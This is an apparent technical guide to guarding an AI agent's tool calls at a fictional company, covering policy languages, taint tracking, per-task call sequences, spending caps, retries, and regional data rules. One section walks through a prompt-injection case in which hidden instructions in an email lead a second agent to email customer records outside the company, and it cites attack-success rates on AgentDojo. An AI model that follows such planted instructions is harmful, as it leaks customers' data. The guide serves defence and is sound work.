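AWS also limits each engine to 25 temporal policies, each policy to three temporal operators, and the window to 24 hours. Because of the 24-hour limit, Brindle can't use this history to restrict customers to one free bicycle swap a month, and has to record swaps in its own database. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends the engine's active sessions. The next request in each session fails, and the program has to start again with an empty history, so Brindle should make these changes when few employees are working.

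InfoQ reports that AWS intends the open-source Dogwood interpreter for exploring and testing the language and advises against using it for production decisions. A company that wants to run Dogwood itself in production would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. AWS made Dogwood a separate language because the automated analysis available for Cedar is not available for temporal conditions.

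### Following data between agents

A Dogwood rule can check whether the agent read a stranger's email before it sent a message, but not whether the email influenced the message. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, records which earlier events each event may depend on, even when the events belong to different agents.

Suppose one Brindle agent summarises incoming mail and another handles customer accounts. A stranger's email contains hidden instructions, and the first agent copies them into its summary. The second agent reads the summary, opens a customer's record and emails the details to an outside address. The second agent never read the original email, and it uses `send_email` every day, so a rule that checks only the call has little basis for blocking it.

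FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A rule for this case might read:

```
Tainted(e) :- FromStranger(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- EmailsOutsider(a), Tainted(a), UsesCustomerData(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it came from a stranger or depends on another tainted event. The second line uses the same label it defines, so the label passes from the email to the summary and then to the outgoing message, however many steps lie between them. A similar pair of lines would define `UsesCustomerData`.

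Palumbo and colleagues tested this kind of rule on a group of agents that assess links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it queried a US drug-label database, and approval in one agent's session did not carry over to another. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents that were refused had to obtain approval and try again.

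FORGE cautiously assumes that each model message depends on everything in the conversation the model received, so one untrusted email can taint everything that follows. This caution reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in some of the tool results. A GPT-4o agent that saw the user's request again after each batch of results completed 83.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. When FORGE also blocked every consequential call made after the agent had read untrusted content, attack success fell to 0.6 per cent, but task completion fell to 33.2 per cent. A second policy, which checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from, let 0.9 per cent of attacks through and kept completion at 62.5 per cent. Brindle's agent reads customers' emails all day, so blanket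 rules about untrusted text would stop most of its work.

### Allowing a sequence of calls

Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, instead writes a new policy for each task. The policy is an extended regular expression, a pattern normally used to match text, that describes the sequences of tool calls that could complete the task. The engine refuses any call that doesn't continue one of these sequences.

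Suppose an employee asks the agent to send order B-5512 to the new address in the customer's latest email. In Sapien's notation, the policy might be:

```
read_email@mail . get_order(order_id="B-5512") .
change_delivery_address(order_id="B-5512",
                        new_address=PREDICATE(address_in_mail))
```

A dot means "then", and `@mail` stores the result of reading the email. `address_in_mail` is a short Python function that checks whether the proposed address appears in the email. The agent must read the email and look up the order before it changes anything. It cannot change a different order or make up an address, and after one change the policy allows no further calls. Other symbols allow a choice between steps, repetition, or two jobs whose steps may alternate.

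A single-call rule could restrict the tool and the order number, but it could not compare the address with an email that the agent had not read when the task began. A company-wide rule in FORGE could check that the address came from an email, but only this task's policy specifies that the agent should change this order once and then stop. If an impostor wrote the email, the impostor's address passes the check, because the employee told the agent to use the address in the email. Brindle's fixed rules should therefore still apply to every call.

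Some instructions don't specify the steps in advance, as when an employee asks the agent to work through a to-do list on a web page. In these cases, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. It can also ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The answer isn't deterministic, but it can only make the policy stricter, because a tool call must still pass the other checks.

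### Rules drafted by a language model

Brindle's handbook contains hundreds of sentences, and turning each into code by hand would take a long time. AWS offers a tool that uses a language model to translate such documents into Dogwood. The tool first splits the text into single requirements and sets aside those the language can't express. It then translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools with their arguments and results. A compiler checks that each draft is valid code and refers only to names that exist. If a draft fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for a limited number of rounds. The tool returns each rule beside the sentence it came from and lists the sentences it set aside.

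Much of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in the original policy. "No more than three address changes a day" might apply to each order, each customer or each employee. It might count refused attempts or only successful changes, and a day could mean the calendar date or the last 24 hours. The translator has to choose one reading, and the resulting code will look equally definite whichever one it chooses. AWS advises authors to specify these details in the document before translating it.

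*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a similar system for Cedar. One model writes the rules. Cedar's tools check for syntax errors, names that don't exist, conflicts and rules with no effect, and a second model compares the draft's meaning with the source text. The researchers gave the system an invented hospital policy of 88 rules, 23 of which an earlier team had coded by hand. They then replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent through the Cedar rules.

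The rules blocked 91 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks with the agent's basic tools, including all 89 in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their system covers more of the policy than the hand-coded rules did. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing, and agents may have skipped those steps. But rules that wrongly blocked all writing would also have blocked all 89 runs. The test did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules. Some of the rules came from the earlier team's program code because the policy text did not contain them.

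In tests of Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues had models write a policy for each task from the user's request and the tool documentation, without showing them any outside content that might contain an attack. With these policies, agents on four models completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for a simple list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the policies ruled out 65 per cent of attacks and the list ruled out 32 per cent.

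Most of the remaining attacks depended on the content of a message or file, which fixed checks can't judge. Some, however, succeeded because the policy was looser than it needed to be. One policy restricted which payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Policies could also be too strict. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database said "London Luxury". Generating a policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, depending on the model, which is a long wait for a small task like changing an address.

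### When the translation is wrong

If a rule is mistranslated, the engine will apply the mistake to every call, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction may get it right next time. Staff may also trust the rule more than they would a prompt, because it looks authoritative. Palumbo and colleagues accept that a model's translation has no formal guarantee, since the model may leave out a clause or add one that the source doesn't support.

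Automated analysis can catch some mistakes in a rule because it examines all possible requests instead of a handful of examples. AWS turns Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and searches them for contradictions. In one of its examples, a rule requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, so it can never allow anything. In another, a discount rule accepts quantities of at least 100 or below 100, so it accepts every quantity. The analysis also compares rules with one another, and would find that a `forbid` on refunds under $500 to Gold customers cancels a `permit` for refunds under $100 to the same customers. When somebody edits a policy, the analysis reports whether the new version allows more or less than the old one, which is easy to misjudge when the edit adds a condition to an exception.

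A rule can pass all these checks and still differ from what its author meant. Brindle's `issue_refund` tool takes amounts in cents. If a model turns "no refund above €200" into `amount_cents <= 200`, the rule is valid and consistent but blocks every refund above €2. If the tool took whole euros and the model wrote the limit in cents, the rule would allow refunds of up to €20,000.

One of AWS's translations carries a less obvious risk. The sentence "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" becomes a `permit` with verification as its condition. This works as long as no other `permit` covers transfers. If the bank later adds a `permit` for transfers by senior staff, those staff can make transfers without verification, even though the original rule hasn't changed. Cedar's analysis can't find this problem because the rule depends on earlier events.

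AWS therefore leaves the final judgement to the document's owner, who can read each rule beside its source sentence. Reading may not be enough, because `amount_cents <= 200` looks plausible next to "€200". The reviewer should also work through a few calls by hand, including calls the rule should allow, calls it should deny and calls exactly at the limit. The €45 refund for the missing bicycle arrives as 4500 and fails the condition, which reveals the error before it affects a customer.

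## Capping billing calls and spending

Brindle allows each customer account at most three refunds and €200 in refunds a day. A program that enforces these limits has to determine which earlier refunds still count and whose allowance each new one uses. It also has to apply the limits correctly when two refunds arrive at the same moment or the payment service doesn't reply.

### Three ways to count calls

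A fixed window counts the calls in each clock period, such as a minute, and resets to zero when the next period begins. With a limit of 60 calls a minute, an agent can make 60 calls at 12:00:59 and another 60 at 12:01:00, so 120 calls pass within about two seconds without breaking the limit for either minute. A daily cap has the same weakness, because a customer could receive €200 just before midnight and another €200 just after it. The company also has to choose a time zone. According to *Issuing spending controls*, from the payment company Stripe, daily limits on the cards it issues start at midnight UTC, which is early evening in Chicago.

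A sliding window counts the calls made in the 60 seconds before the current one. With a limit of 60, no stretch of 60 seconds can contain more than 60 calls. The program has to store the time of each allowed call for a minute, which takes more memory than a single counter. For a limit of three refunds a day, the extra memory hardly matters, since the payment database records refunds anyway.

A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the average rate. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. (These are not the tokens of text that a language model processes.) Each call removes one token, and the program refuses a call when less than one token is left. Over *t* seconds, an agent can make at most *b* + *rt* calls, because the bucket starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more. With a capacity of 10 and a refill of one token a second,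 up to 70 calls can pass in a minute. To keep every minute to 60 calls with the same capacity, Brindle would have to lower the refill to 50 tokens a minute.

In pseudocode, with *b* = 10 and *r* = 1:

```
function allow(key, now):
    bucket = load(key)              # a new key starts with 10 tokens
    elapsed = now - bucket.updated_at
    bucket.tokens = min(10, bucket.tokens + elapsed * 1)
    bucket.updated_at = now

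    allowed = bucket.tokens >= 1
    if allowed:
        bucket.tokens = bucket.tokens - 1

    save(key, bucket)
    return allowed
```

Everything from `load` to `save` has to run as one uninterrupted step for each key, or two simultaneous calls could spend the same token.

A product's settings may not show which method it uses. Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, tested AWS's gateway with a limit of two requests a minute. After one refusal, the gateway returned a suggested wait of 30 seconds, the time a bucket takes to gain one token at two tokens a minute. But after a quiet period, 14 requests in a row went through. By the formula above, the bucket must have held far more than two tokens. Kamino recommends watching such a limit for several minutes before judging whether it works.

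A limit on web requests can also be misleading, because one tool call may take several requests. The documentation of agentgateway, another gateway for agent traffic, describes a test client that sends three web requests for each tool call: one to open the connection, one to list the tools and one to make the call. A bucket of 15 requests therefore allows only five tool calls. Brindle should count `issue_refund` calls rather than web requests, because otherwise an update to the client could change how many calls the limit allows.

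A token bucket suits Brindle's customer lookups because an employee may reasonably open ten records in a few seconds and then none for an hour. Refunds are rare and cost money, so a cap on the daily total suits them better.

### From calls to money

A limit on calls restricts spending only if each call also has a maximum amount. If Brindle allowed five refunds of any size an hour, one refund of $50,000 would be within the limit. With a maximum of $200 per refund, refunds would total at most $1,000 an hour.

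A maximum per call does not by itself limit total spending. One of AWS's example policies lets a user with the right permission make any transfer under $10,000, so ten transfers of $9,999 would all pass and move $99,990.

The loss bound depends on the limit key, which is whatever the program counts against, such as a session or a customer. If *K* keys are in use, each key allows *N* calls per window, and each call can cost at most *A*, then

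maximum loss per window = *K* × *N* × *A*.

If the limit is five refunds an hour of at most $200 each, the company can lose $1,000 an hour per key. If the key is the session and 20 sessions are running, it can lose $20,000 in that hour without any session exceeding its limit.

The possible loss under an hourly limit also grows with time. An agent that starts looping at 6 p.m. on Friday and continues until 8 a.m. on Monday runs for 62 hours. At $1,000 an hour, Brindle can lose $62,000 through a single key. Brindle should therefore add a daily or weekly limit to any hourly limit on money.

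A limit on the running total is simpler to reason about. If the refunds for each key may not exceed a sum *S* per window, the maximum loss is *K* × *S*, however the agent divides the money. It is still useful to limit the number of refunds too, because a €200 total alone would allow 20,000 refunds of one cent. *Velocity controls*, documentation from the American bank Cross River, describes card controls that track both the total amount and the number of transactions, over fixed or rolling periods.

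The running total has to add up the right things:

- `issue_refund` takes a currency as well as an amount, so the program must convert dollars and euros to one currency or keep a separate total for each.
- If the tool accepts negative amounts, a "refund" of minus €100 would lower the total and make room for more. The program should reject any amount that isn't positive.
- Account credit costs Brindle money too, so the tool that grants it should use up the same allowance.

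### Choosing limit keys

Every limit key leaves some way for the total loss to grow.

| Limit key | What the limit restricts | How losses can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Spending in one run of calls | More sessions, each with a new allowance |
| Customer account | Money sent to one customer | Refunds to many different customers |
| Staff member | Spending through one login | Many employees' agents failing at once |
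| Whole company | All spending through the tool | It can't within the window, but one faulty agent can use up everyone's allowance |

Brindle's limit of €200 per customer prevents one customer from collecting refund after refund, but it does little to stop a faulty agent that works through the customer list. If Brindle has 6,000 customers, the rule permits refunds of €1.2 million a day.

The company could add limits of €1,000 a day for each employee and €5,000 for the whole business, and require every refund to pass all three checks. The company-wide limit then caps losses at €5,000 a day, and the employee limit stops a single faulty agent from blocking all other refunds. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) uses the same arrangement for traffic. In its example, a group of basic users shares 100 requests a minute and each user may make at most 20, so it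 takes at least five users to exhaust the group's allowance.

Each key should be a trusted attribute. `issue_refund` takes a customer number and an invoice number, both written by the model. If the program counts the refund against the stated customer but pays whoever paid the invoice, the model can avoid the cap by giving another customer's number. The program should look up the invoice in the database and count the refund against the account that owns it.

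The agent also must not be able to create new keys. Payment card issuers have had to deal with the same problem, since a new card could otherwise bring a new allowance. Stripe applies a card's spending limits across all the cards it replaces, and a cardholder's limits across all of that person's cards. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes giving each agent a virtual card with its own limit. *Agent cards*, from the business banking company Mercury, describes a similar product in which only a person can set a spending limit or unfreeze a card. A faulty agent can't issue itself more cards, so the most it can lose is the sum of the limits on the cards it has received.

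### When two refunds arrive together

Suppose Brindle limits its refunds to $3,000 a day and has already paid $2,500. Two sessions each request a $400 refund at the same moment. Both checks read the $2,500 total before either refund is added to it, so each calculates a new total of $2,900, which is under the limit. Both refunds go through, and the real total is $3,300.

Programmers call this a race condition. It can happen even with a single agent, because a model can request several tool calls in one reply and the program may run them in parallel. The excess can also be larger than one refund. If 20 such calls all read the old total, Brindle pays out $8,000 more and ends the day at $10,500.

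To fix this, the program has to check the total and reserve the money in one atomic step, meaning a step that no other call can interrupt, before it contacts the payment service. A database can do this with a conditional update:

```sql
UPDATE refund_totals
SET    used_cents = used_cents + 40000
WHERE  limit_key = 'company-usd'
AND    day = '2026-10-07'
AND    used_cents + 40000 <= 300000;
```

If both refunds arrive together, the database updates the row for one and makes the other wait. The total is now $2,900. The database then tests the condition again for the waiting refund, which would bring the total to $3,300, so the condition fails and the row stays unchanged. Because no row changed, the program rejects the refund.

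Each day's row has to exist before the first refund, or the update will change nothing and the program will refuse every call. Replacing the update with a separate read and write of the total is unsafe, even inside a database transaction (a group of operations that succeed or fail together), because under the default settings of many databases, two transactions can read the same old total.

Brindle has to reserve money against the customer's, the employee's and the company's limits. It should make all three updates in one transaction and cancel it if any update fails. Otherwise a refund that the company limit blocks could still use up the customer's allowance. The same transaction should create a record of the refund, marked "reserved", so that each reservation belongs to a particular payment. When the payment succeeds, the program marks the record "paid". If the payment definitely fails,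 it returns the reserved amount to all three totals.

Brindle cannot leave this to the payment provider. Stripe's *Rate limits* explains that Stripe locks an object during some operations so that simultaneous requests don't interfere with each other. But Brindle's two refunds may belong to different payments, and a lock on one payment doesn't protect a total across all payments.

Even a provider's own spending limit may lag behind the spending. Stripe says it totals card purchases on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so an agent that makes several purchases within that time could exceed its card's limit. Tips and fees that arrive later can also push the total over. If Brindle gives an agent a card to buy spare parts, it should set the limit somewhat below the amount it can afford to lose.

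### Retries after a timeout

Suppose the program reserves €45 of the day's allowance, sends the refund to the payment service and gets no reply for 30 seconds. It can't tell whether the service has paid the customer, so a new request could pay the customer twice, and returning the €45 to the allowance could make the allowance too high.

An idempotency key lets the program retry a payment request without moving the money twice. The key is a unique string that the program sends with the original request and every retry, so that the payment service can recognise them as the same operation. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works in version 1 of the company's API. Once Stripe starts to carry out a request, it saves the result under the key and returns it for later requests with the same key. If a later request has different parameters, such as another amount, Stripe returns an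 error instead.

The protection has a time limit. Stripe keeps each key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it, after which a request with the old key counts as a new one. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore gives these instructions for a request whose outcome is unknown:

1. Retry with the same key and the same parameters during the first 24 hours.
2. Don't switch to a new key while the original request might still have succeeded.
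3. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, stop retrying and find out what happened from the payment records.
4. If those don't settle it, contact Stripe before repeating the payment.

A payment may have gone through even if the program receives an error. Status 500 means that Stripe's own servers had a fault. Stripe treats the outcome as unknown, because the operation may have taken effect before the fault. Repeating the request with the same idempotency key only returns the saved error, so the program has to look up the payment or refund. Status 409 can mean that the original request is still running. The program should then wait and retry with the same key, since a new key could start a second payment.

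Other providers have similar rules. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* lists refunds among the operations that accept such keys, which expire after 24 hours by default.

Stripe's software libraries can generate idempotency keys for their automatic retries, but they treat each new call as a separate operation. If an agent's model sees a timeout and writes another `issue_refund` request, the program makes a new call, and the library may generate a new key. The tool call's identifier can't serve as the key either, because the model's second request has a different one.

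Brindle's program should therefore create the key itself, store it in the refund record along with the reservation, and send it with every attempt. Before creating another refund for an invoice, the program should check whether an earlier refund for that invoice has an unknown outcome. If so, it continues with the existing refund and its key, however the model labels the new request. A retry uses no more of the allowance, because the money is already reserved.

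Stripe also suggests deriving a key from an existing object, such as a shopping cart. For refunds, the invoice number would be a poor key. A customer might receive €20 for a late delivery and, later the same day, another €20 for a broken lamp on the same invoice. Stripe would return the saved result of the first refund, and the agent would tell the customer about a second refund that never happened. Using a number that Brindle assigns to each approved refund as the key avoids this.

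The reservation should stay until the program has confirmed whether the refund was paid. If the program crashes after reserving the money, the record will still be marked "reserved" when it restarts. A cleanup job that releases old reservations could free money that Brindle has already paid out, so the job should check with the payment service first. An idempotency key prevents duplicates of one refund, but it doesn't stop an agent from requesting ten separate refunds with ten different keys.

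### Spending limits in Dogwood

Dogwood, AWS's policy language for rules that depend on earlier calls, can count events and add up amounts. One of AWS's examples limits an agent to three money transfers in five minutes. The rule counts the session's authorised transfer requests from the past five minutes, including the current one, and blocks the current one if the count is above three. The agent regains one transfer when the oldest is more than five minutes old.

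Another example adds up the amounts and forbids any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. If each transfer is 1,000, two pass and the third fails. Allowing a total of exactly 3,000 requires `>` instead of `>=`. Because the window is only five minutes, an agent that transfers just under 3,000 in each one can move almost 36,000 an hour. A further AWS example uses a 24-hour window and requires the total to stay below 60,000.

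Adapted to Brindle's €200 limit for each customer, the rule might read:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Billing___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"brindle-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (point: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Billing___issue_refund"::request{
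          eventResource: resource,
          input.customer_id: context.input.customer_id,
          input.amount_cents: cents
        } && tp(point)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 20000
};
```

The line with `customer_id` restricts the sum to refunds for the same customer. `point` marks where each refund occurred in the history, so two refunds of €45 count separately. The rule works only if all amounts are in euros and the model has given the right customer number, so Brindle would still have to check both.

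The rule counts `request` events, which include authorised refunds that later failed at the payment service, so it may block a legitimate refund after a failure. Counting `response` events would avoid that, but the engine records a response only after the call has finished, so if several refunds were in progress at once, the total would omit all of them. Even with `request` events, Brindle should test simultaneous calls, because AWS timestamps each event for ordering but does not guarantee how the engine handles two requests that arrive together.

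More seriously, each new session starts a new total, so AWS warns against relying on its count rule to stop a determined caller. An employee who opens 20 conversations gets 20 allowances, even if Brindle's own program assigns the session identifiers.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new identifier for each conversation in most cases. For limits that should hold across conversations, such as ten transfers a day, it suggests giving each user a stable identifier. The gateway ties each session to the caller's verified identity, so two employees who use the same identifier still have separate histories. Without a login, everyone who sends the same identifier shares one history, and AWS calls the rules advisory.

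One of its examples, under the heading of per-user budgets, limits each session to $100 of tool calls and gives each user's session a unique identifier. This keeps users' budgets separate, but a user who starts another session gets another $100. The limit applies to the user only if the program keeps the same identifier across that user's sessions.

A stable identifier for each employee would help Brindle, but it would have two drawbacks. Other rules that depend on history would also carry over between unrelated conversations, so opening a confidential file in the morning could block an ordinary email in the afternoon. Because any change to a temporal policy ends the current sessions, a change at noon would also give every employee a new allowance for the rest of the day.

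It still wouldn't enforce the limit per customer, because two employees have separate histories and could each refund the same customer €200. Brindle can use Dogwood to stop a conversation that has gone wrong, but the customer and company totals belong in the payment database, where every session reads the same numbers.

### Rate limits on AWS's gateway

AgentCore's gateway also has rate limits that work separately from Dogwood and don't depend on a session identifier. A limit can use as its key a field from the caller's verified login (such as the user's identity or role), the name of a tool or model, or a combination of these. If the key is the user's identity, an employee who starts a new conversation keeps the same allowance.

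However, the gateway counts only traffic, not spending. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* describes limits on requests, simultaneous connections and the tokens that language models process. AWS's *RateConfig* allows request limits only per second or per minute. Limits can't be keyed to a tool's arguments, so Brindle can't set a separate limit for each `customer_id`. It could limit each employee to two refund requests a minute, which would slow down a looping agent, but the gateway can't enforce a daily limit of three refunds or €200.

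Token limits help control the cost of running the agent itself. Before sending a request to a model, the gateway estimates the input tokens and deducts them from the allowance. After the reply, it corrects the figure to include the actual input and output. An agent can therefore exceed the limit while replies are pending. Kamino set a limit of 300 tokens a minute and sent calls in quick succession, each using about 210 tokens. Three passed, using about 630 tokens in total, before the gateway refused the fourth.

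A per-minute limit can still allow a large daily bill. In AWS's example, each basic user gets 20,000 tokens a minute, or 28.8 million a day if an agent runs nonstop. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $144 per user per day. If Brindle wants a lower maximum, it needs a separate daily budget.

The identity on the request depends on how the agent logs in. If the agent exchanges the employee's login token for one that still names the employee, the gateway counts its tool calls against that person. If the agent obtains its own token, the request identifies only the agent, and the limits for individual employees don't apply as intended. AWS advises adding a limit for the agent's identity in this case. It also warns against counting calls by a field that changes constantly, such as each token's serial number, because every new token would get a new allowance.

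According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, these limits fail open by default: if the rate-limit service is down or the gateway can't determine a key's value, the call goes through. Failing open suits traffic control but not a spending cap. AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. It says the web firewall that customers can attach to the same gateway fails closed by default.

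Changes to a limit can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway. Setting an agent's rate to zero blocks its calls, but an agent that makes five calls a second could make another 150 before the change takes effect. To stop refunds in an emergency, Brindle should have a switch that the refund tool checks before every payment.

The gateway applies its rate limits before its access policies, so a request that a policy denies still counts toward the limit. An agent that keeps trying a forbidden tool could therefore exhaust a limit it shares with other users. AWS suggests setting a rate limit of zero for groups that the policy would always refuse, which blocks their requests without affecting anyone else's limit.

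### Refusing a call without starting a loop

After a refusal, the agent needs to know whether trying again could work. Waiting a few seconds may help after too many calls in a minute, but it won't restore a daily refund allowance. For the customer with €170 already refunded today, Brindle's tool could return:

> This €45 refund would put the customer over their daily limit of €200. No money has moved. Do not retry or split the refund. The limit resets at midnight UTC. A billing supervisor can review the request before then.

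The message tells the agent not to split the refund because it might otherwise pay €30 now and leave the customer waiting for the rest. The cap still applies if the agent ignores this. In a long conversation, the model may lose track of the message, so the program should also receive the answer in a field that ordinary code can read, such as `retry: never` or `retry_after: 30`.

Payment services already send signals of this kind. Stripe's responses can include one header that indicates whether to retry and another that identifies the rate limit the caller exceeded. AWS's gateway names the limit and gives a waiting time, but the waiting time can be misleading. When Kamino blocked a model by setting its rate to zero, the gateway still returned a waiting time of 60 seconds. A program that followed it would retry every minute until the block ended.

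The program should handle short waits without asking the model. Each time the model handles a retry, the company pays for another model call, and the model may change the request. Stripe recommends exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. It also recommends adding a random amount to each wait. Otherwise, 20 sessions refused at the same moment would all retry at once.

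Only one part of the system should retry failed calls. If a payment library makes three attempts for each call, the tool calls the library three times, and the model requests the refund three times, the payment service could receive 27 requests. Using the same idempotency key for all 27 would prevent duplicate refunds, but the service would still receive every request.

Brindle also needs a limit on refused calls, because these don't use up the refund allowance. The program could remove `issue_refund` from the agent's tool list after three refusals in a session and tell the employee why. It should count every refusal for a tool, not just repeats of an identical request, since an agent may try €45, then €44.99, then €44. A limit on model calls per task would catch loops that move between tools.

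Dogwood can enforce part of this outside the agent program. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after a session's request to view an account balance fails. Brindle could write a similar rule that blocks refunds for three minutes after a refused refund. Each further attempt would add another refusal to the history and extend the block, so an agent that kept trying would stay blocked. The rule would also block refunds after ordinary errors from the payment service, because Dogwood records errors and refusals as the same kind of event. Brindle would therefore have to let the tool retry an existing refund without sending a new request through the gateway.

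## Limiting customer records by region

Brindle's region rule lets the agent open a record only if the customer is in the same region as the employee using the agent. Limiting data "by region" may also mean restricting where a company stores its records or where computers process them.

### Reading, storing and processing

| Question | What determines the answer | Example at Brindle |
|---|---|---|
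| Whose records may an employee's agent read? | A check on every read | An employee in Dublin can open the record of a customer in Lyon |
| Where does the company store the records? | The location of the database, its copies and its backups | The database is in Frankfurt, but one backup is in Virginia |
| Where do computers process the records? | The location of the agent program, the tools and the model's provider | The program sends the Lyon record to a model running in Oregon |

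Brindle's rule controls only who may read a record. When the Dublin employee asks about the customer in Lyon, the rule allows the call and the tool returns the record to the agent program, which sends it to the model's provider as part of the conversation. If the provider runs the model in Oregon, the record leaves Europe even though the rule worked as intended.

A limit based on the user's region is easy to confuse with one based on where the data is stored or where the customer lives. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reproduces an AWS design from June 2026 for an insurance company. One rule stops users in the EU from opening individual claims, and a code comment describes this as a GDPR data-residency requirement. But the rule doesn't affect where the insurer stores the claims or where the model runs. It also doesn't depend on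 where the claimant lives, so it wouldn't stop a user in the United States from opening a European's claim.

### When access counts as a transfer

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The law doesn't define "transfer", so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a test in EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A transfer takes place if

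- the GDPR applies to an organisation's handling of the data,
- that organisation sends the data to another organisation or makes the data available to it, and
- the other organisation is outside the EEA.

Remote access can meet this test even if the data only appear on a screen. In one EDPB example, a support company outside the EU views data that its European clients store in the EU, which counts as a transfer. Brindle therefore can't rule out transfers just by keeping its database in Frankfurt.

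In another example, an employee of a Polish company is on a business trip outside the EU and opens the company's database from his laptop. This is not a transfer, because he is part of the company. If he then sends the data to another organisation in that country, that is a transfer.

Suppose an Irish company in the Brindle group is responsible for European customers' data. A model provider that processes data on Brindle's behalf is in much the same position as the contractors in the EDPB's examples, although those examples don't mention AI.

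| Situation | Is it a transfer? |
|---|---|
| A Dublin employee opens the Lyon record on a trip to Chicago | No |
| Staff of Brindle's separate American company open it from Chicago | Yes, in most cases |
| The agent program sends it to a model provider in the United States | Yes |
| A provider in Ireland passes it to a subcontractor in the United States | Yes, and the provider is the one making the transfer |
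| The Irish subsidiary of an American provider processes it only in the EU, with no access from outside | No, unless the subsidiary hands it to foreign authorities |

The guidelines are less clear about an employee of the Irish company who lives in Chicago. National Law Review, an American legal news site, suggests that the reasoning about the business trip may also apply to such employees, but the EDPB's example covers only the trip.

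The GDPR allows transfers if, for example, the European Commission has decided that the other country protects data adequately, or the two organisations have signed the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Even without a transfer, a company remains responsible for risks abroad, and the EDPB says the company may have to forbid employees to take laptops to certain countries.

An access rule is a poor substitute for a check on transfers. It allows the Dublin employee to read a record that the program then sends to Oregon, and it would block a colleague on the same payroll in Chicago, whose access might not be a transfer. But because the rule limits European sessions to European records, Brindle's program can send all the model requests from those sessions to a provider that processes data in the EEA. The company still has to check the provider's contract for subcontractors and support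 staff outside the EEA.

### Six customers and four calls

Brindle's database contains these customers, among others:

| Customer | Name | City | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-20418 | Claire Martin | Lyon | `europe` |
| C-20433 | David Martin | Chicago | `north_america` |
| C-20457 | Eva Peeters | Ghent | `europe` |
| C-20460 | Louise Martin | Montreal | `north_america` |
| C-20471 | Paul Martin | unknown | missing |
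| C-20486 | Ana Costa | Porto | `europe` |

In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
function may_read(staff, customer):
    if staff.region is missing or customer.region is missing:
        return deny
    if staff.region != customer.region:
        return deny
    return allow
```

An employee in Dublin, whose login gives the region `europe`, asks the agent for help with four enquiries.

| Call | Customer's region | Result |
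|---|---|---|
| `get_customer("C-20418")` | `europe` | Allowed |
| `get_customer("C-20433")` | `north_america` | Denied |
| `get_customer("C-20471")` | missing | Denied |
| `search_customers("Martin")` | one `europe`, two `north_america`, one missing | Returns Claire Martin only |

For both denied calls, the tool returns a message that it found no customer with that number in the employee's region. It returns the same message for a number that doesn't exist, so the agent can't use the message to find out which numbers belong to customers elsewhere. The internal log records the real reason, so somebody at Brindle can fill in Paul Martin's region. The search result should also omit the total number of matches, because "1 of 4 shown" would reveal that there are other Martins.

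The rule has to test for missing values before it compares regions. In many programming languages, two missing values count as equal, so without the test, an employee whose login had no region could open the record of every customer with no region.

### Where the two regions come from

The model supplies only the customer number. If `get_customer` also had a `region` argument and the rule relied on it, the agent could open David Martin's record by claiming he was in Europe.

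The employee's region comes from the login. In AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the login system puts the employee's department into a signed token, and AWS notes that a geographic region would work the same way. If anyone alters the token, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects it. The region is only as reliable as the login system's records, so employees shouldn't be able to edit it in their profiles. If an employee moves to a job in another region, the token still contains the old region until it expires.

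The customer's region comes from the database, but it is reliable only if the agent can't change it. If Brindle calculated the region from the delivery address, a Dublin agent could change Claire Martin's address to one in Boston, which would give the whole North American team access to her record. The region should be a separate field that the agent's tools can't change.

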